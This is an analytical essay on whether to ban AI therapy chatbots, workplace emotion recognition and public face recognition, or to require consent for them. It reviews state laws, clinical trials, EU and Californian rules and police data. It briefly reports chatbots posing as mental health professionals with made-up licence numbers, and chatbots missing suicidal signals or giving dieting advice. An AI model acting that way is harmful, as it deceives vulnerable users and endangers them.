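Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, includes Tennessee, although Tennessee's law forbids only claiming that an AI system is a qualified mental health professional. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app maker, lists six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah, but leaves out Colorado and Maine. The table combines Moen's survey with Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).

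| State | Main rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Chatbots are legal but must disclose that they are AI; limits on selling data and targeting advertisements | May 2025 |
| Nevada | No claiming to be a therapist; no system "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care | July 2025 |
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy | August 2025 |
| Vermont | Similar ban, with exceptions that include approved research | June 2026 |
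| Tennessee | No advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | July 2026 |
| Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice | July 2026 |
| Colorado | No AI therapy chatbots; limits on professionals' use of AI | August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Close copy of the Illinois law | June 2026 (Moen) or January 2027 (Becker's) |

California's legislature passed a ban 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). California already required companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial and to follow safety protocols (O'Melveny, 2025). Moen found no federal statute.

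Utah's law goes furthest in regulating the service instead of banning it. A mental health chatbot must tell users that it is not human before they first use it, when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. The company may not sell users' health information or use what they type to target advertisements. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a defence against some legal claims.

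Tennessee's narrower ban on false claims takes very little away from clients, because nobody benefits from wrongly believing that software has a licence. Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* cites a report that chatbots on Instagram posed as mental health professionals and made up licence numbers when users asked. People deceived in this way cannot give informed consent, so the ban makes a consent requirement work better.

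But disclosure does not tell people whether the treatment works or whether it is dangerous for them. It raises the screening rate only if it deters people whom the treatment would harm. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), participants who knew they were using software said they trusted it about as much as they would a professional.

### What the trials found

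That trial was the first of a generative AI therapy chatbot. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, which Dartmouth researchers had built for therapy. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 access for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

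Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2, so about half of the improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot. The reported differences between the groups were 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorders. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large.

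Staff monitored the conversations and intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate answers, such as medical advice. The results therefore apply to a supervised chatbot.

A waiting list is the right comparison for someone who cannot find or afford a therapist, but it is easy to beat because people on it know they are getting no treatment. For people who can see a therapist, the relevant comparison is human therapy. Spytska (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, compared a chatbot with human therapy for 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukraine. Anxiety scores fell by 30–35% with the chatbot and by 45–50% with a therapist.

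Older chatbots used scripted replies, and the evidence for them is weaker. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) gave 70 young adults either two weeks with the chatbot Woebot or an e-book about depression. Woebot reduced depression more than the e-book did, with an effect size of 0.44, but did no better on anxiety. This result is less certain because twelve participants dropped out and Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot. A review by Han Li, Renwen Zhang and colleagues (2023) pooled randomised trials of several chatbots and found an average effect on depression of 0.64, but with a wide confidence interval, from 0.17 to 1.12.

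None of these trials was large enough to measure rare harms. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide per 10,000 users, a trial with 106 users would have about a 1% chance of including a case.

### Harms on record

Evidence of serious harm comes mainly from individual cases. Colorado's bill followed a series of suicides by people who had confided in chatbots, according to AM 1460 The Answer's *Colorado Senate OKs limits on AI in healthcare, youth issues*. Some were adults. Reiley's *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025) describes a 29-year-old woman who had used ChatGPT as a therapist. The chatbot advised her to seek professional help but could not alert anyone. She was also seeing a human therapist but hid her suicidal thoughts from them.

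Cases like this show how a chatbot can fail, but not how often it fails or what the person would have done without it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of those conversations may have made matters worse and others may have kept someone alive, but the estimate does not separate them.

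Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots messages of the kind a client in crisis might send. Some models, including bots sold for therapy, missed indirect signs of suicidal intent and answered the literal question. The researchers also found that models expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. These results are evidence that such failures can happen, but weaker evidence that they are common now, since newer models may do better.

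A chatbot that did well in a trial may not do as well after it is changed. In a randomised trial of 700 women, a scripted version of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, reduced concerns about weight and body shape. The company that ran Tessa later added generative AI, and in 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew the chatbot after users reported that it had given them dieting advice.

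### Where the break-even test points

A ban on AI therapy works better than a consent requirement only if the extra harm it prevents outweighs the extra help it takes away. Whether it does depends on three facts about the people who use these chatbots.

First, the harm has to be serious or common enough to outweigh a moderate benefit to many people. It could be, because a death outweighs many small improvements in mood, but no study has measured how often the harm occurs.

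The second condition is that asking for consent fails to screen out the people most at risk, which is probably true here. People in crisis may be the most willing to agree, just as the heaviest overdraft users were the most likely to opt in. Neither they nor the company can easily predict which conversation will go wrong.

Third, the ban has to stop harmful conversations, not just move them to another product, and the case for the existing bans is weak on this point. If a specialist app leaves Illinois, its users can immediately switch to a general-purpose chatbot. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes the Therabot researchers' warning that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated" for treating clinical symptoms. A law that removes specialist products and leaves general ones could therefore make the average conversation more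 dangerous, as Sri Lanka's later pesticide bans may have done for the average poisoning. If general-purpose models now handle a crisis as well as specialist products, as they may, the ban would prevent little harm.

How much clients lose under a ban also depends on their alternatives. A client who can see a human therapist within a week loses little, and Spytska's results suggest that the client may even be better off. In an area without therapists, the client loses roughly the difference in outcomes between Therabot users and the waiting-list group. A ban therefore looks best where therapy is plentiful, but the states' own explanations for the popularity of chatbots suggest that therapy is often hard to get.

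On this evidence, a ban on false claims passes the test, but a general ban on AI therapy for adults does not clearly pass it. The conclusion about a general ban would change if a study found frequent serious harm among users of specialist apps, or if a state found a way to cover general-purpose chatbots without stopping people from talking to them about their lives.

### Right to Try: consent in place of approval

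In the United States, the Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients replace a regulator's approval with their own consent. Patients may ask for an experimental drug that has completed the first phase of human testing if they have a life-threatening illness, have run out of approved treatments and cannot join a clinical trial. They must consent in writing, but neither the FDA nor an ethics board has to approve the request. Supporters turned to legislation because a federal appeals court had refused in 2007 to recognise a constitutional right to such drugs.

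Very few patients seem to have used the law. The FDA's public summaries count drugs rather than patients, and list about a dozen for 2018 to 2022. At ten patients per drug, that would be about 120 people. The FDA's older *expanded access* programme, which does require the agency's permission, received nearly 5,800 requests between 2012 and 2015, and the Government Accountability Office (2017) found that the agency allowed 99% of them.

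The FDA was therefore seldom the obstacle. Under either route the manufacturer must also agree, and it may have too little of the drug or worry that a bad outcome will hurt the drug's prospects. Right to Try let patients consent but did not require anyone to supply the drug.

Low use doesn't show that consent can safely replace approval, or that patients don't want the choice. It is also a poor guide to what would happen if states lifted their bans on AI therapy. A chatbot company can serve another client for almost nothing and usually wants to, so lifting the bans would have a much larger effect than the low use suggests.

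### Licences, supervision and end dates

Licensing products can work better than either an outright ban or a consent requirement alone when products differ in quality and experts can measure the difference but clients cannot. Vermont's conditional ban comes closest to this approach. It exempts software that the FDA has authorised, cleared or approved if a licensed professional prescribes or recommends it, according to PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI only therapy and tightens data broker rules*.

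The route has to be affordable, however, because an exemption that no product can qualify for would leave the good uses banned. Woebot shut down its app in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. When the FDA's advisers discussed such products that November, the agency had not authorised any mental health device based on generative AI. Tessa's history suggests that a licence should require new tests after a major change to the software.

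*Supervised use* works best when mistakes are visible in the conversation and a person can step in before the mistakes do damage. The Therabot staff intervened 28 times for 106 users, or about once for every four people. At that rate, a service with a million users would need about 264,000 interventions over a similar period. This would be expensive, but much cheaper than a million courses of therapy. Requiring a professional to watch every conversation live would remove most of that saving and most of the benefit to people who cannot get a therapist. Requiring approval from two specialists, as Britain does for valproate, would have the same drawback.

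An *expiry date* suits a ban on something valuable when better evidence should arrive within a few years. Supporters then have to make their case again to keep the ban. The Illinois Act has no expiry date, required review or express exemption for research. It covers services offered "to the public", and the Therabot team recruited participants through national advertising, so a university might hesitate to run a similar trial there. The Vermont Legislature (2026) exempts studies that an ethics or privacy board has approved. Without such an exemption, lawmakers may know no more when a temporary ban expires than when they passed it.

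*Mandatory review* leaves the ban in place until lawmakers change it. It is the better choice if a lapse could cause deaths, or if the industry would find it easier to block a renewal than to win a repeal. However, legislators can receive a report and do nothing. A state could reduce that risk by setting the test in advance. For example, it could promise to license chatbots that match human therapy in two independent trials and whose makers report every serious incident.

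## Emotion recognition at work and in school

*Emotion recognition* software measures a person's face, voice or body to infer what they feel. Unlike most adults who use a therapy chatbot, employees and pupils seldom choose the software that an employer or school uses to judge their moods, and whoever asks for their agreement often controls their pay or grades.

*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes a woman who answers patients' calls for the American health company Kaiser Permanente. She has a hoarse voice, and she struggled with software that scored her empathy.

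### What the software measures

Software that reads faces locates points around the eyes, brows and mouth, classifies their movements and attaches a label such as "anger". Voice software uses pitch, loudness and pace. Other products use heart rate, sweat or typing rhythm. Employers can buy these tools to find call-centre staff who sound impatient or applicants who look enthusiastic, and schools can buy them to find pupils who seem bored.

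Computers can detect a lowered brow fairly well, but inferring what someone feels from it is much harder. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on faces, found that adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache. Suppose employees are angry 5% of the time, and scowl 5% of the time when they are not. In 1,000 moments there would be 15 angry scowls and about 48 scowls without anger. Software that detected scowls perfectly and reported anger each time would be wrong about three times in four.

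Software also has difficulty recognizing emotion in voices. In a 2024 research competition, teams used software to sort natural speech from podcasts into eight emotional categories. The best entry scored about 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that software can identify what speakers feel, because the correct answers were listeners' judgments of how each speaker sounded.

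The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Rhue (2018) ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial systems, and both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. One rated Black players as angrier than white players who smiled as much.

More accurate software would reduce these errors but could make the intrusion worse, because a manager could then learn who was depressed or afraid of losing their job. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) surveyed 395 American adults, some of whom expected to have to hide or fake their feelings under such monitoring.

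### The price of refusing

Suppose monitoring would do an employee 5 units of harm through stress and lost privacy. She thinks there is a 10% chance that refusing would lose her a promotion worth 100 units, an expected loss of 10, so she agrees. This can happen even if her manager never threatened her or noticed who refused. Her consent shows only that she expects monitoring to harm her less than refusing would.

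Refusing can end up harming a worker even if the employer starts with no view about people who refuse. Peppet (2011) explains how in *Unraveling Privacy*. People with favourable information disclose it to stand out, which makes everyone else look worse, so the next most favourable group discloses too. This *unravelling* continues until refusing to disclose looks like admitting that the information is unfavourable.

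Suppose an employer offers voluntary monitoring that scores calmness from 0 to 100. Employees know roughly how they would score, and the scores are spread evenly. If nobody takes part, the manager assumes everyone scores 50, so employees above 50 gain by joining. The manager then assumes the rest average 25, so those between 25 and 50 join as well, and so on down the scale.

If being monitored is as bad for each person as losing 10 points, the process stops at a score of 20. Someone with that score ends up with 10 after joining and subtracting the 10 points, and also with 10 after staying out, because the manager assumes that the people who stay out average 10. The 80% who score higher join. The average score that the manager attributes to employees is still 50, but monitoring leaves employees 8 points worse off on average than if nobody could join. Those who score above 60 still gain, so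 a ban would leave them worse off. If the scores are accurate and relevant to the job, a ban would also deprive the employer of useful information.

Peppet notes that unravelling can stall, for example when people do not know their own scores or observers draw no conclusion from silence. But it can happen even if the software is inaccurate, as long as the manager trusts it. A law that only forbids employers to ask for scores would not stop unravelling, because employees rated calm could still volunteer theirs. The law would also have to prevent employers from using the scores.

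### A Swedish school with parents' consent

In 2018 a secondary school in Skellefteå, Sweden, used face recognition for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The school obtained explicit consent from the pupils' guardians, and pupils could decline to take part. The system did not judge emotions, but a school asking for consent to emotion recognition would have the same power over the people it asked.

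The Swedish data protection authority nevertheless fined the municipality's school board 200,000 kronor (nearly €20,000) in August 2019. It held that the parents' consent was invalid because pupils depend on their school for grades and future opportunities. The authority also found that the school could have taken attendance in less intrusive ways and had not assessed the risks properly.

The board estimated that teachers spent about 17,000 hours a year recording attendance, and it had hoped to reduce that time. A simpler electronic register might have saved many of those hours. The decision in effect turned a consent requirement into a ban on this use, but it came months after the trial ended. If the statute had contained a ban, the school would have known beforehand that the use was prohibited.

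### What Article 5 covers

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not ban emotion recognition at work, as Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) points out. Lawmakers later added the ban as point (f) of Article 5, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons but none for people who consent.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives two reasons for the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education: the technology's weak scientific basis and the imbalance of power in these settings. Better software would weaken only the first reason. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but classed as "high-risk", which brings additional duties.

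The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days after the ban began to apply. The guidelines define the workplace broadly, as any physical or virtual space where people work, and also include recruitment. Education covers every level and admissions procedures. But the guidelines limit the ban to inferences from *biometric data*, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. The table combines examples from the Future of Privacy Forum, CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* and HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

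| Use | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an applicant's emotions from a video interview | Yes | Recruitment counts as work |
| Inferring an employee's emotions from typing patterns | Yes | Typing patterns are biometric data |
| Monitoring staff for stress or burnout | Yes | General wellbeing is not a medical reason |
| Inferring an employee's emotions from written text | No | Text is not biometric data |
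| Detecting a pilot's fatigue | No | Fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion |
| Detecting the emotions of a call centre's customers | No | The ban protects workers and students |

Some cases are harder to classify:

- *Customers and staff on the same recording.* A call centre may analyse its customers' voices, but the software may pick up employees' emotions too. The guidelines require safeguards and say that the employer must not track its staff.
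- *Emotion recognition as a side function.* Software that transcribes meetings may also infer how participants feel. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a secondary function.
- *Online courses.* CMS lists emotion detection in an online language course as outside the ban, while the Dutch data protection authority counts online learning as education. The ban would presumably apply if a university required its students to take the course.

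The ban is easy to avoid because it doesn't cover text. An employer can transcribe a call and have a language model judge from the words alone whether the employee was angry. This could do the employee much the same harm as a banned system. It would probably be legal under point (f), although data protection law would still apply.

At least one national authority has begun to check compliance with Article 5. Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices, including in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). But in *EU AI Act Shock*, an opinion piece in the trade press, Scott (2026) complains that vendors still offer call centres dashboards that read agents' emotions from their voices.

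In 2022, before the AI Act, the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority ordered the bank to stop and stressed that employees were in a subordinate position. The authority had to assess the bank's reasons and safeguards, whereas under Article 5 of the AI Act it would mainly have to show that the software inferred employees' emotions from their voices.

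#### California's version

California adopted a similar ban on 30 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states or to collect data from their nervous systems. It makes no exception for employees who consent.

California's ban appears to cover more types of evidence than Europe's. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it as covering predictions from biometric data, but the law's text has no such limit, and its definition of surveillance tools includes those that collect employees' communications. Analysing the words of a call may therefore be illegal in California. However, the law protects "employees" and does not mention applicants. It also lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety" without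 defining safety, while the EU guidelines limit their safety exception to protecting life and health.

The penalties are small, at up to $500 per violation, compared with a maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover in the EU. If each monitored employee counted as one violation, a firm with 1,000 of them could owe up to $500,000, but the law does not define how to count violations. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that amendments removed employees' right to sue, which leaves enforcement largely to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

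### The lie detector precedent

American employers once asked applicants to take polygraph tests, which were also supposed to reveal inner states from the body. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner then judges whether the person is lying. The National Research Council (2003) later concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for screening employees.

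The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test. They also may not use, accept or ask about test results. This second rule stops unravelling, because an honest applicant gains nothing by volunteering a result that the employer may not accept. Workers cannot waive these rights by contract, except in a signed settlement of a complaint or lawsuit under the Act.

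The Act has several exemptions:

- Federal, state and local governments may test their own employees, and federal agencies may test some contractors in defence and intelligence.
- Some security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs may test certain applicants.
- Any private employer may request a test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if the employee had access to the property and there is reasonable suspicion. The employer must explain the suspicion in writing, and the employee may refuse or stop the test.

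Before the Act, Americans took an estimated two million polygraph tests a year, mostly for private employers. The Act largely ended routine screening by those employers, but Katwala (2019), writing in the Guardian, reported an estimate of 2.5 million tests a year nationwide. Neither figure is an official count, and they may not be comparable. If both are roughly right, testing by police forces, government agencies and other exempt users has made up for much of the drop. The ban changed who is tested, but it may not have reduced the total number of tests.

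Employers could also turn to written honesty tests, which ask, for example, whether an applicant has ever stolen from work. The Act does not cover these tests because it defines a lie detector as a device. John E. Reid and Associates, a leading polygraph firm, had sold one for decades. Many employers used such tests before 1988, and there is no reliable count of how many adopted them because of the Act.

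The written tests may work better, but they are not precise. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct at work, but only 0.15 with job performance. Massachusetts closed the gap by including written examinations in its own definition of a lie detector test. Europe's lawmakers face a similar choice about whether to cover software that infers emotions from text.

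### Consent to an AI video interview

Illinois instead chose consent for AI in hiring. Its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act has applied since 2020 to employers that use AI to analyse applicants' recorded interviews. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants about the AI, explain how it works and what characteristics it evaluates, and obtain their consent. Applicants may later have the video deleted. Maryland similarly requires applicants to sign a waiver before an employer uses face recognition in an interview.

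The Illinois Act forbids AI analysis of applicants who refuse it, but does not require the employer to interview them another way. An applicant may therefore have to choose between agreeing and losing a chance at the job. People who need the job most are the least able to refuse, even if they expect the software to misjudge them because of their voice or a facial difference. The screening rate is therefore probably low.

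Little is known about compliance. The Act sets no penalty for ignoring the consent rule, and there appears to be no public count of the employers that ask or the applicants who refuse. New York City's law offers a rough comparison, although it requires notice and a bias audit rather than consent. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices from 13. Some of the others may not have used software that the law covers, but the researchers could not tell because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies.

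HireVue, a prominent supplier of video interviews, gave up face analysis without a ban. It announced in 2021 that it had stopped scoring applicants' facial movements, after privacy campaigners criticized the practice and the company found that these movements added little to its predictions. Employers using HireVue would therefore have lost almost nothing under a ban. The decision is not evidence of how useful HireVue's analysis of applicants' words was, and neither the European ban nor a rule limited to faces would stop that analysis.

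Illinois has since added a rule that, from January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, even if applicants have consented. This protects people who could not realistically refuse, but someone still has to detect the discrimination.

### Fatigue, accessibility and research

Fatigue detection has the strongest case for being allowed, because a tired driver endangers other people. The EU ban does not cover it, since fatigue is not an emotion. Software that detected a driver's rage might qualify for the safety exception if it was necessary to protect life. The guidelines do not allow employers to reuse data collected for safety, so a bus company could not add the readings to a driver's performance review. An inspector would have to check the company's files to confirm this, which is harder than finding a camera in the cab.

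Accessibility is a harder case for a ban. In a study of 71 autistic children, Voss, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) gave some of them smart glasses that identified the emotions on other people's faces. Children who used the glasses at home alongside their usual therapy improved more on one measure of social skills than those who had only the therapy. A pupil might want the same help in class. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the medical exception should cover therapeutic uses only if the device is a certified medical device, so an ordinary app might not qualify. The glasses would also read the faces of classmates who hadn't consented, but showing one pupil a momentary cue harms those classmates less than a record kept by the school.

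The ban has no exception for research, although Europe's data protection authorities had suggested one. However, the AI Act as a whole does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university can therefore build software to study emotions in a classroom, subject to data protection and ethics rules, but it may not be able to use a commercial product in the same study.

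The exceptions preserve most of the uses with good evidence. The clearest loss is stress or burnout monitoring that an employee wants. Employees can still get much of the benefit by buying a watch that estimates stress and keeping the readings from their employer. But if calm employees began showing their readings to managers, everyone else would again feel pressure to share theirs. The polygraph law forbids employers to accept volunteered results, but Article 5 has no equivalent rule.

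## Face recognition in public places

Unlike an employer, the operator of a camera above a shopping street does not know whom to ask for consent. Operators often install these cameras to identify the people walking past.

### Unlocking a phone and searching a crowd

Face recognition software converts a picture of a face into a *template*, a set of numbers that describes the face, and calculates how similar two templates are. In *verification*, or one-to-one matching, it checks a face against a single stored template, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. The owner chose to record the template and can use a passcode instead, so consent is easy to get and refusing is only a minor inconvenience. Consent is less meaningful when whoever asks for it has power over the person, as in the Swedish school's attendance trial.

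*Identification*, or one-to-many matching, compares a face with a whole list. London's Metropolitan Police, or Met, does this live on the street. The press summary of the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) outlines the process:

1. Police load a *watchlist*, which holds the templates of the people they are looking for.
2. A camera films everyone who passes, and software makes a template of each face.
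3. The software compares each of these templates with those on the watchlist.
4. If two are similar enough, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.
5. If there is no match, the system deletes the template at once.

A face recognition system has to scan a passer-by's face before it can check whether they have consented. If 10,000 people walk past and 6,000 of them have agreed to be recognised, the system has to scan the other 4,000 too in order to find those 6,000. Keeping a list of people who refuse would not help, because the operator would have to store their face templates and still scan everyone to find them. In police work, a system limited to volunteers would also find almost nobody the police were looking for, because wanted people would refuse.

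An operator can sometimes solve this by separating people physically. A stadium could have one entrance for ticket holders who have enrolled and another, out of the camera's view, for everyone else, but an operator can't separate people this way on a pavement.

### Can anyone consent to face surveillance?

*The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2019) argues that people may be unable to give valid consent even when the operator could ask them. It builds on a book by the legal scholar Nancy Kim about when consent should count, and makes two main arguments.

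People cannot judge the risk that face recognition poses to them. A face template can stay useful for decades, the person it describes cannot easily change their face, and nobody knows which lists a future operator will compare it with. The voice actor who licensed recordings for audiobooks had the same difficulty.

The other argument would apply even if everyone understood the risk. Strangers could in theory find out who people in a crowd are, but it would take too much effort. Selinger and Hartzog call this protection *obscurity*. Northeastern University's *How can we protect our privacy in the era of facial recognition?* explains Hartzog's view that each person who agrees to face recognition shrinks the group in which everyone else can go unidentified. Suppose 1,000 people live in a building with a camera at the door. If 900 of them enrol, a resident the camera does not recognise must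 be one of the other 100. If 990 enrol, that resident must be one of ten. Unlike Ben, who lost his privacy because he resembled Ana, these residents lose theirs because so few others remain unenrolled.

Hartzog and Selinger want to ban face recognition completely, including for unlocking phones and in emergencies. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, they argue that harmless uses accustom people to the technology until they accept dangerous ones. This is a prediction about public opinion, and the record so far is mixed. Police use in London has spread from vans to cameras on lampposts and then to handheld devices, which 100 officers were trying out in November, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group. But millions of Americans were already unlocking phones with their faces when American cities began to ban government use in 2019.

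The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, wants to ban government use of face recognition but allow private use with written opt-in consent. It would also forbid companies from selling face templates, and from charging people more or making them wait longer if they refuse consent. Its reasons for not banning private use include phone security and research. For example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis software and found racial and gender bias, and a broad private ban could have made their tests illegal.

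In practice, both positions would end private searches of crowds, because EFF's opt-in rule would, as EFF points out, stop a shop from scanning everyone who walks in. The positions differ mainly on phones, research and demonstrations with volunteers. EFF has the better argument on these, because a phone that recognises only its owner reveals nothing about people who prefer a passcode.

In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) restates EFF's case against government use, which is that the technology is too dangerous in police hands even if it is fully accurate. Diane Poitras, who headed Quebec's privacy regulator, took a middle position in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca. She agreed that citizens can seldom give informed consent to something so complex, and suggested that the law authorise some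 uses and prohibit others even when people consent.

### What live police searches have found

Supporters of regulated police use cite its results. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, 24% of them for violence against women and girls. More than 1,400 people were charged or cautioned. Some of them might have been caught without face recognition, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

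The number of people scanned for each arrest varies widely. The figures in the table come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) and Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

| Operation | People or faces scanned | Arrests | Scans per arrest | False alerts |
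|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, south London: fixed cameras, six months | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 | not reported |
| Western Australia: 100 deployments, five months | 1,380,882 | 122 | about 11,300 | 9 |
| London rail police trial, costing £320,000 | over 500,000 | none directly | – | 1 |

The Croydon cameras may also have deterred crime. The British Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. It gives no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the fall may have had other causes.

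Police usually compare false alerts with the number of faces scanned, which in Western Australia gives an error rate of 0.00065%. But Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) reports that the system produced only 292 alerts, so about 3% of them were wrong. The first rate is a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, while an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the second. Both are low, but the number of errors grows with the number of scans. The Met reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in 2025. At that rate, scanning each of London's roughly nine million residents once a day would produce about 36 false alerts a day, or 13,000 a year.

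These errors may not affect all ethnic groups equally. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people the Met's system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. Ten is a small number, but even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, errors unrelated to race would produce eight or more Black people out of ten only about 1% of the time. The Met cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory which found the software balanced across ethnic groups at the settings the force uses. Both findings could be right, because if Black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, Black passers-by will have more lookalikes on it, even if the software compares every pair of faces equally well.

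None of the ten was arrested, but a mistaken stop can still be frightening. In February 2024 the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

Correct alerts also lead police to stop people who have committed no new offence. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Whether the other 79 stops were a benefit or a harm depends on how closely one thinks police should supervise people on the register.

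### Wrongful arrests from recorded images

The best-documented wrongful arrests come from another practice, in which police take a face from a recording of a crime and search for it in a database. The system returns the most similar faces, even if the culprit is not in the database. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes a Florida force that treated such results as sufficient grounds for arrest. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union filed two lawsuits in 2026 over wrongful arrests, one in Florida and one in Maryland.

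British police inspectors found a similar risk. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know a match was "intelligence rather than evidence", and others uploaded blurred pictures. The software was also more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office says a new algorithm without this bias will be available to police forces in 2027.

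When Detroit's police settled a wrongful arrest case in 2024, they agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone. This rule still lets police use searches to find leads, but targets the step that causes the harm, which is arresting someone without investigating further. A better algorithm would not make officers do the rest of the investigation. The rule is also fairly easy to check, because the case file should contain the other evidence.

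### Illinois puts a price on missing consent

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is America's best-known consent requirement for face recognition. Before collecting a face template or fingerprint, a company must tell people in writing what it will collect, why and for how long, and must get a written release. The company may not sell the data even with consent. The law does not apply to government agencies or contractors working for them.

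People whose rights the company violates can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they do not have to show any other injury. This makes the law much easier to enforce than most consent requirements, since a claimant mainly has to show that the company collected the data without a release.

In 2023 the same court ruled that each scan was a separate violation, in a case about fingerprint scans of workers at the restaurant chain White Castle. The company estimated that it might owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion in damages. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. Under that limit, White Castle would owe between $9.5 million and $47.5 million for collecting the fingerprints. The amendment also confirmed that people can consent with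 an electronic signature.

Most lawsuits under the Act have concerned time clocks, where employers could easily have asked workers for consent. The Act lets employers make signing a release a condition of employment, so unlike the GDPR, it does not require consent to be freely given. It has been far better at making employers ask for consent than at protecting workers' right to refuse.

The effect on consumer technology was larger. EFF cites Facebook's agreement to pay $650 million over a feature that suggested whom to tag in photographs. Facebook made the feature opt-in in 2019 and said that over a third of its daily users had opted in. In 2021 it shut the feature down worldwide and deleted the face templates of more than a billion people. Some blind users lost descriptions that named the friends in a picture. Facebook cited wider public concern and uncertain regulation for the shutdown,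 so the Illinois law was probably one cause among several.

Other companies withheld products from Illinois. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognises faces, and Google left the state out in 2018 when it launched an app feature that matched selfies to paintings. Someone taking a selfie could easily have consented, so the law kept people from a harmless use that it was meant to allow.

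### Clearview: a consent law that led to a ban

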